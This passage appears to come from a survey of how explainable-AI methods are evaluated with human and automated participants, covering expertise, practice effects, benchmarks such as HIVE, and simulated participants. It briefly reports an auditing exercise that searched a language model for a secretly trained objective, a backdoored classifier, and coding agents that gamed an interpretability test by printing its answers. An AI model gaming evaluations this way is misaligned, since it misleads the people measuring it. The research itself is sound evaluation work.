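These percentages appear to leave out neutral ratings. Ninety-six people judging 12 correct readings would give 1,152 judgements per script, but the published counts add up to 1,144 and 1,097. So among people who took a side, more than half accepted a typical Kannada error. They still accepted correct readings far more often than wrong ones, so they were not guessing at random. Averaging the success rates for correct and incorrect readings gives 88% for familiar digits and 67% for Kannada, compared with 50% for chance.

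Because the same people judged both scripts, differences in intelligence or motivation can't explain the gap, but differences between the scripts might. Although Ford and Keane matched the images on a computed measure of similarity, Kannada digits could still be harder to tell apart. Adding a group of people who read both scripts would settle this. If they spotted errors equally well in both, the gap among English speakers would come from unfamiliarity with Kannada.

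Ford and Keane also conclude that the example images did not help people find errors in Kannada, the unfamiliar script. Their experiment can't support that, because everyone saw the examples every time, and so it didn't measure how many errors people would catch without them. It also can't show whether explanations narrow or widen the gap between people who know a subject and people who don't.

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, compared several explanations across two groups. They used Quizbowl, a trivia game in which a question appears word by word and players can interrupt to answer. Players gain ten points for a correct answer and lose five for a wrong one. Each player had an AI teammate and saw some combination of three displays: the AI's top guesses with scores, a passage of evidence for its best guess, and highlights on the important words. The researchers chose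 the combination at random for each question, and sometimes showed none of them.

Of the single displays, highlights helped the experts most and the evidence passage helped the novices most. Experts benefited further from seeing highlights and evidence together, but novices did not. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that experienced players know when they can safely look away from the question.

Help from the AI also led novices to answer earlier. They waited much longer than experts without it, but with it they answered at about the same point as experts and were less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the AI too much, while experts could ignore its bad suggestions.

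The reversal in the ranking is the sort of result that this design exists to find, but the groups differed in more than knowledge:

- The experts were enthusiasts who competed against each other, while the novices, recruited on Mechanical Turk, played alone.
- The 30 experts in the analysis answered 66 questions each on average, and the 30 novices answered 20, so the experts had more than three times as much practice with the displays.
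- Novices had to finish with a positive score, which excluded those who did worst.

The evidence about novices is also limited. Feng and Boyd-Graber fitted a separate regression to each group, with a term for every player, question and combination of displays. For the novices, that meant estimating about 200 quantities from 600 answers. The finding that novices answered too early is easier to believe than the ranking of the displays because it is based on simpler averages.

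Both studies measured how well people worked with an AI or checked its answers, and subject knowledge gives people an independent way to do that. A quiz expert who already suspects the answer is Copernicus can compare the AI's guess with their own. In forward simulation, domain experts might even do worse than novices if they give the answer they know is correct instead of predicting the model's.

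The order of the cases can affect experts more than novices. Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Nourani, King and Ragan in which domain experts trusted an AI more if they first saw it get cases right than if they first saw it make mistakes. The order made no difference to novices, who overestimated the AI's accuracy either way. If every participant sees the same opening cases, a few early errors could create or hide a difference between the groups. Shuffling the cases for each participant prevents this.

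### Data scientists who trusted their tools too much

People who know machine learning often fail to be suspicious of a strange chart. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted problems in the data. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Each participant received a tutorial and either SHAP or a tool that displays an additive model as curves, and answered questions that touched on six issues.

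Participants noticed 2.5 of the six issues on average, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. This average overstates how well they read the charts, because two of the issues required little skill at reading them. Ten of the 11 participants doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model. The other four issues were faults in the data that the charts could have helped to expose, and participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 opportunities. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

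Some participants used the tools to explain away oddities. One saw the jump at age 38, could not account for it, and decided it made sense because the chart showed it clearly. Others trusted a tool because it was popular. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same flawed data. For about half of the participants, the researchers rearranged the names on the charts so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were not significantly less willing to deploy it. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for use.

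Neither study included novices, so the results can't show that expertise makes people more trusting. In Kaur and colleagues' study, the more experienced data scientists were less enthusiastic about deploying a model with nonsensical explanations. The results do show that people who work in machine learning can still misread its tools. Several experts in Naqvi and colleagues' study made a different kind of mistake, blaming SHAP for faults that lay elsewhere. Habitual trust or distrust of a tool can lead to mistakes, so researchers should record which tools participants already use and what they think of them.

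Experts' lower ratings are also a poor substitute for a test. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) had ten machine-learning novices and ten experts use three kinds of explanation in a no-code program. Novices tended to rate the explanations more highly (p = 0.08), while experts complained more about missing detail. Between 80% and 100% of participants completed each task, but the paper doesn't report success separately for the two groups. The experts may have noticed real gaps in the explanations or simply had higher standards.

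By contrast, Gleaves and colleagues found that people familiar with machine learning felt that the systems supported them better and helped them discover new patterns, but this did not necessarily lead to meaningful insights.

### Specialists looking for a hidden flaw

All these tasks are short, and specialists may show their skill only in longer work. One realistic job is auditing, in which someone searches a model for an unknown problem. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which another researcher wrote after long discussions with Olah, describes an early version called the auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a neural network, for example so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the cases the network gets wrong.

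The game has a known right answer, like a forced-choice test, but players can't guess it from a short list. Unlike forward simulation, the game also tests whether people can find a problem that nobody has pointed out to them.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing exercise in which teams searched a language model for an objective that the researchers had trained into it and kept secret. This task is much closer to a safety researcher's work than matching photographs is. But the exercise is weak evidence about skill because the teams had different access to the model, so a team that found less may have been less skilled or may have had less to examine. The exercise also had no group of novices with the same access as the specialists, so it can't measure how much the specialists' training contributed.

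To compare experts with novices, researchers would have to give both groups the same access, tools and time. They would also need some teams without the interpretability tools, since a good auditor might find the flaw just by questioning the model. Recording how long each team took and which partial clues it found would give more information than recording only whether it succeeded.

The main obstacle is the number of teams needed. If experts found the flaw 75% of the time and novices 50%, a study that recorded only success or failure would need about 58 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having each team audit several altered models would reduce that number, but less than proportionally, because a strong team will tend to do well on all of them. Teams would also improve from one audit to the next, so the researchers should vary the order of the models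 and report the first audit separately.

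## Designing and judging a benchmark

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing explanation methods from different teams. The comparison is fair only if every team tests similar people after similar practice.

### What to report

The designers should first describe the intended readers specifically enough to recruit them, for example as "loan applicants who will see one decision" rather than "end users". They should then publish a table with a row for each level of expertise and a column for each amount of practice. An empty cell shows that nobody has tested, say, radiologists after ten hours of practice.

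For each group and method, the table should give the score at first exposure, the score after a fixed amount of practice, and how much practice people needed to reach a stated target. A group without explanations should take the same tests. Some people will never reach the target, so the designers should also report how many did. The invented results below are for one group of analysts.

| Method | First exposure | After 10 hours | Hours to reach 75% |
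|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 55% | 70% | 16 |
| Heatmaps | 67% | 74% | 11 |
| Example images | 63% | 79% | 7 |
| Written rules | 57% | 84% | 5 |

Heatmaps add 12 points at first exposure but only 4 after ten hours, because people without explanations have nearly caught up by then. Written rules add almost nothing at first, but they save 11 hours of training.

The same format works for tasks other than forward simulation. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, for example, defines debugging utility as how much more often people fix a model's errors with an explanation than without one.

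### Merging the results into one number

A single number per method would make a simple league table, but it depends on who the designers think will use the explanation. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, define the value of an explanation ξ as

M(ξ) = E[φ], averaged over pairs (H, AI) drawn from a population ρ,

where H is a person, AI is the system they use, and φ is the result that matters, such as accuracy. The population can include people with different levels of expertise. Changing the mix of people can change which method wins.

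The next table shows this for the invented results. It combines each method's gain over the baseline at first exposure with its gain after ten hours, using three weights.

| Weight on first exposure | Heatmaps | Example images | Written rules | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.4 | 8.2 | 4.4 | Heatmaps |
| 50% | 8.0 | 8.5 | 8.0 | Example images |
| 20% | 5.6 | 8.8 | 11.6 | Written rules |

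Someone who knows how people will use the explanation can work out how to weight the first-exposure and later scores. For the bank's customers, first exposure should get all the weight. An analyst who uses a tool full-time for six months spends only about 1% of that time in the first ten hours, so the later score should get nearly all the weight. A general benchmark has no particular group of users, so any weights its designers choose will be arbitrary. Including the hours of practice is even harder, because someone has to decide how many points of accuracy an hour of training is worth.

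If one method leads on every separate result, it will have the best combined score with any weights, so the combined score adds nothing. Otherwise the weights can decide which method wins. Designers who still want a combined score should fix the weights before collecting data and publish the separate results next to it, because a single number can hide important differences between them. For example, the Utility score for attribution maps hid the fact that Saliency had caught up with Integrated Gradients by the last test.

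### HIVE

HIVE, short for Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations, is a benchmark for explanations of image classifiers. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each, or 950 people in all. They tested four methods:

- Grad-CAM produces heatmaps.
- BagNet also produces heatmaps, but it is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the image.
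- ProtoPNet matches parts of the image to patches of training photographs.
- ProtoTree does the same in a series of yes-or-no decisions.

Most of the studies used photographs of birds, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four possible predictions, each with an explanation, and picked the correct one, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows the results for birds. The last column covers only photographs the AI classified correctly.

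| Method | Accepted correct predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Picked the correct prediction out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People most need explanations when the AI is wrong, but in those cases accuracy on the distinction task fell to 26.4% with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet. The researchers did not run this test for the other two methods.

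The comparison between methods is rough because the tasks differed. In the distinction task, people using ProtoPNet judged four photographs instead of ten because its explanations took so long to read. People using ProtoTree made only the last two decisions in a tree with up to ten steps.

Kim and colleagues attribute the acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But they had no group without explanations, so they can't show that the explanations caused the acceptance. They argue that such a group would have had no relevant information, because the labels were hidden. This justifies comparing the distinction scores with chance, but not the conclusion about acceptance, because people with no information may still tend to say yes. If participants would have accepted 65% of the predictions without explanations, the explanations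 made little difference.

HIVE's scores are close to first-exposure scores. Before starting, participants read a description of the method and saw one correct and one incorrect prediction with explanations. The ProtoTree group also did two warm-up exercises with a simple tree for sorting fruit. Average session length ranged from 6.6 to 13.6 minutes, and participants learned their scores only at the end. They weren't tested again later, so we don't know whether people would do better with ProtoTree after an hour of practice. This question is particularly important because ProtoTree is complex.

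Participants in *HIVE* rated their machine-learning experience at 2.5 on average, between having heard of it and knowing the basics, with a standard deviation of 1.0. *HIVE* does not report results separately by experience level, and the background questions described in its supplementary material do not cover knowledge of birds. It therefore fills one cell of the recommended table, for crowd workers at first exposure. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal evaluation would involve domain experts or users of a real application.

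Participants also rated their own understanding three times, on a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. The average was 3.7 after they read about the method and 3.8 after the task, but it fell to 3.5 after they saw their scores. This drop occurred in 16 of the 19 studies. One participant, surprised by a low score, wrote, "I thought I had a good idea of the model". Doing the task had not corrected this impression, so a benchmark that includes ratings should state whether participants gave them before or after seeing their scores.

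### What a fuller benchmark would cost

HIVE was cheap to run. One Grad-CAM study with 50 people cost $70 in total, at $12 an hour. Adding specialists costs far more.

Suppose a benchmark compares two methods in two groups, crowd workers and specialists, with 64 people in each of the four cells and one hour per person. Colin and colleagues paid about $16 an hour in their 2026 study of image features. For specialists, $70 an hour is an assumption, and actual rates will vary by profession. The payments are then

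128 × $16 + 128 × $70 = $2,048 + $8,960 = $11,008.

With a standard deviation of 20 points, as before, this is enough to detect a 10-point difference between the methods within either group, or an interaction of about 14 points.

If neither method is the no-explanation baseline, the benchmark needs two more cells. That raises the total to 384 people and $16,512. Giving everyone 20 hours instead of one would raise the payments to about $330,000.

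Finding 128 specialists is likely to be harder than paying them. Naqvi and colleagues needed 290 survey responses to find 12 experts who completed their SHAP study. At that rate, 128 experts would require about 3,100 responses. Recruiting through communities of enthusiasts can help. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) describes interviews with 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds, who each received $30 for about an hour.

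That study is a good model for reporting expertise. It includes a table of participants by their knowledge of birds and of AI (low, medium or high for each), and also reports how often they used the app. Each of the table's nine cells contains one to three people, which was enough to learn what different users wanted from explanations but would be far too few for a benchmark score.

### Getting more from fewer specialists

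If each person uses both methods and their two scores correlate at 0.5, a study with 34 crowd workers and 34 specialists can detect about the same 14-point interaction as one with the 256 people above. Paying them for two hours each costs about $5,850. But people already know the test format when they reach the second method, so only their first session gives a clean first-exposure score.

Researchers can also ask each specialist many more questions. Studies in psychophysics, the study of how people perceive things, often do this. In *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images (2026)*, 20 people each judged 300 times whether an ambiguous picture showed a duck or a rabbit. The aim was to measure each person's biases and sensitivity precisely.

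If each person answers 300 questions per method with accuracy around 70%, the margin of error for the difference between their two scores is about 7 points. A benchmark could then report that eight of nine radiologists did better with heatmaps, which is more useful to a hospital than an imprecise average. However, answering 600 questions gives people a lot of practice, so this design is better for measuring trained judgements. Asking more questions also doesn't make nine radiologists representative of the profession.

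### Predicting human answers from image similarity

An automatic measure would avoid the need to recruit participants, but it has to predict how well the intended readers would do, and some common measures don't. Kim and colleagues calculated how well Grad-CAM heatmaps covered the object in each image and found almost no correlation between that coverage and participants' confidence in the predictions.

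Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, got much better results by having a program take the same forced-choice test as people. Here E⁺ and E⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating reference images, and q⁺ and q⁻ are the two new images, of which q⁺ is the right answer. The program uses DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of how similar two pictures look. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between a new image and a set of references, the estimated probability of a correct answer is

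p = σ(α · {[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)]}).

The function σ converts any number into a probability p between 0 and 1, and α controls how strongly a difference in similarity affects p. A feature's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 questions. The researchers set α using 5% of the features in the ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability dataset from the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues.

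The scores correlated with human scores at 0.98 across models and 0.80 across individual features. Because human answers vary by chance, even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82 for individual features. The researchers also used the score to pick the 42 untested features predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest in each of two models. In a new study, 236 crowd workers found the first set easier than random features and the second set harder.

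They then scored more than 70 million features in 835 models, which would have cost over $1 billion with human participants. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable features, with a correlation of about −0.5.

The human answers came from crowd workers seeing each feature for the first time, so the score estimates how well such a person would do. Because the formula doesn't account for practice, a low score can't show whether a feature would still be hard to understand after a week of study.

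The elimination shortcut that inflates human scores on this test also raises the formula's score. The second bracketed term is positive whenever the wrong image resembles the weakly activating references, so the score can exceed 50% even if the strongly activating references contain no useful information.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens (2025)* introduced other computed measures, such as the clarity of the theme shared by a feature's example images. These measures correlated with human judgements at above 0.74. They also often outperformed the human participants, which the paper treats as a sign of reliability. This could be a problem for a benchmark of human interpretability, because a program that finds themes people miss will rate some features as clearer than people find them.

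### Language models as participants

Language models can read an explanation and answer questions about it, so researchers have begun to use them as simulated participants. An early attempt, *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), ran a version of one user study with seven language models as participants. The models reproduced most of the original study's conclusions, but the level of agreement varied by model.

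Kenny and colleagues tested 14 models on adaptations of five human studies and compared how people and models ranked the explanations. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This is less impressive than it looks because three of the five studies had only three conditions to rank, and a random order of three has an even chance of a correlation of 0.5 or more.

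A simulated participant can rank explanations correctly even when its scores are wrong. Suppose people score 70% with explanation A and 64% with B, and a language model overestimates these scores by 10 and 13 points. Its estimates of 80% and 77% still put A first. Kenny and colleagues show that the ranking is preserved when the two errors differ by less than the gap between the human averages. Simulations are therefore least reliable for comparing methods with similar human scores, where a benchmark is most needed.

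Only one of the five studies used specialists as participants, and the language models' agreement with the human results was most uncertain for that study. In the original study, 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a model's training data. Only 5 of the 14 language models had a 95% interval for agreement entirely above zero, and two ranked the explanations in nearly the opposite order to the human results. The specialists' expertise may not be the reason, because the differences between the human averages were also small.

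Asking one model the same question 100 times does not simulate 100 different people. Kenny and colleagues point out that the repeated answers show variation in the model's output, but not whether the model has reproduced human differences in expertise or attention. Models can also struggle to play a novice. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight (2026)* describes simulated non-experts who had to be able to answer that they didn't know or didn't care. GPT-5 and a Claude model could not keep to this role, but DeepSeek R1 could. It agreed with human annotators 68% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time.

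Simulated participants may also know the subject so well that they barely use the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers. The language models predicted more than 70% of the outputs correctly on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. The classifiers were wrong in half the test cases, so always giving the true class would have scored only 50%. Adding explanations made only a small difference.

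*ConSim (2025)*, which introduced this method, had tried to prevent such shortcuts by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues found that a fake explanation could then beat every real one by revealing which class each label stood for. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models might behave differently. *ConSim* presents simulated users as a way to decide which human studies are worth running, not as a replacement for those studies.

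### Other automated readers

Some researchers deliberately measure how interpretable a model is to machines. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) scored statistical models by whether a language model could answer questions about their behaviour from a printed description. They then had coding agents design models to score well. Some of these models inflated their scores by printing answers to the test questions, and did much worse on questions the agents had not seen. Singh and colleagues state that the models are meant for AI agents to read, and that it is unclear how well the score measures interpretability for people.

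*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)* describes an automated version of a test given after training. One network learns to predict a model's output from examples with explanations, and another learns from the same examples without them. The second network provides the no-explanation baseline that many human studies lack. But both networks have the same architecture as the model they predict, so they may learn from patterns that no person would notice.

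Automated readers can also differ in how actively they investigate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents (2026)* compares an AI agent that runs its own experiments on a model with a language model that interprets a fixed set of results in one pass. The one-pass reader is closer to a person at first exposure, and the agent is closer to someone who can freely query the model being studied.

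Researchers often check an automated judge against a few people, and the choice of people limits what the check can establish. *C²R (2026)* compared GPT-5-mini with three annotators recruited at a university, who had high-school-level English. The model's predictions about when features would activate matched the annotators' 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.74. *From Input to Output (2026)* used two researchers with experience in interpretability. One agreed with the automated score on 38 of 40 features, and the other on 37. In *RouterInterp (2026)*, a small study, a language model agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

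| Automated substitute | Closest human or machine reader |
|---|---|
| Machine Interpretability Score | A crowd worker seeing a feature for the first time |
| Simulated participants in Kenny and colleagues' study | An average participant, usually a non-expert |
| Simulators in Poché and colleagues' study | Someone who knows the subject and makes little use of the explanation |
| Tests by Singh and colleagues | An AI agent reading a printed description |
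| Trained networks in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* | A practised reader with the same architecture as the model |
| GPT-5-mini in *C²R* | A university-recruited annotator |

Substitutes are useful for narrowing 50 designs to five. People from the intended group should then test those five, after as much practice as they would have in real use.

### Ten questions to ask about a published study

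1. **Who is the explanation for, and did those people take part?** If crowd workers replaced doctors, the paper should explain why the task doesn't need medical knowledge.
2. **What did participants already know, and how did the researchers check?** Look for separate information about the subject, machine learning, the explanation method and the particular model.
3. **How much practice came before the scored answers?** Count the tutorial, the practice questions and any earlier scored questions with feedback.
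4. **How well did people do without an explanation after the same practice?** Comparing their scores with chance is enough only if people without the explanation would have nothing to go on.
5. **Did the explanation describe the model accurately?** *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* warns that most studies don't check this thoroughly beforehand, and may measure only a placebo effect.
6. **Could people have answered correctly without understanding the model?** They might have eliminated the wrong answer, remembered a similar case or found the answer in the explanation.
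7. **Whom did the researchers turn away?** In *VisionLogic (2025)*, people who failed either of two screening sessions could not continue to training. Scores from such a study describe people who learn the task quickly.
8. **Were people still improving when the study ended?** If so, the final score is not a ceiling. Look for individual results as well as the average.
9. **How large a difference could the study have missed?** Look for an interval around each difference, especially if the paper calls it not significant.
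10. **When did the researchers choose the scoring rule?** If they chose the baseline correction or the weights after seeing the results, check whether another reasonable choice would change the winner.
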